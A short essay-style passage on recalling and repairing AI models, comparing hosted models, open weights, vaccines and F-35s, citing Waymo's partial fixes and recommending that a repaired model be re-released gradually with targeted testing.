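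Developers of hosted models can usually withdraw their product within hours, an advantage over the other industries. Nobody could take back a polio vaccine that children had already received, and an F-35 needs a hangar and spare parts for repairs. Open weights are closer to the vaccine, since the developer can't retrieve them. Even after returning users to an older version, the developer still has to repair the new one. Waymo updated its cars to fix problems with construction zones and school buses, but the updates didn't fully solve either problem. An AI developer should therefore treat a repaired model as a new release, starting again with a small group of users and testing specifically for the fault it claims to have fixed.
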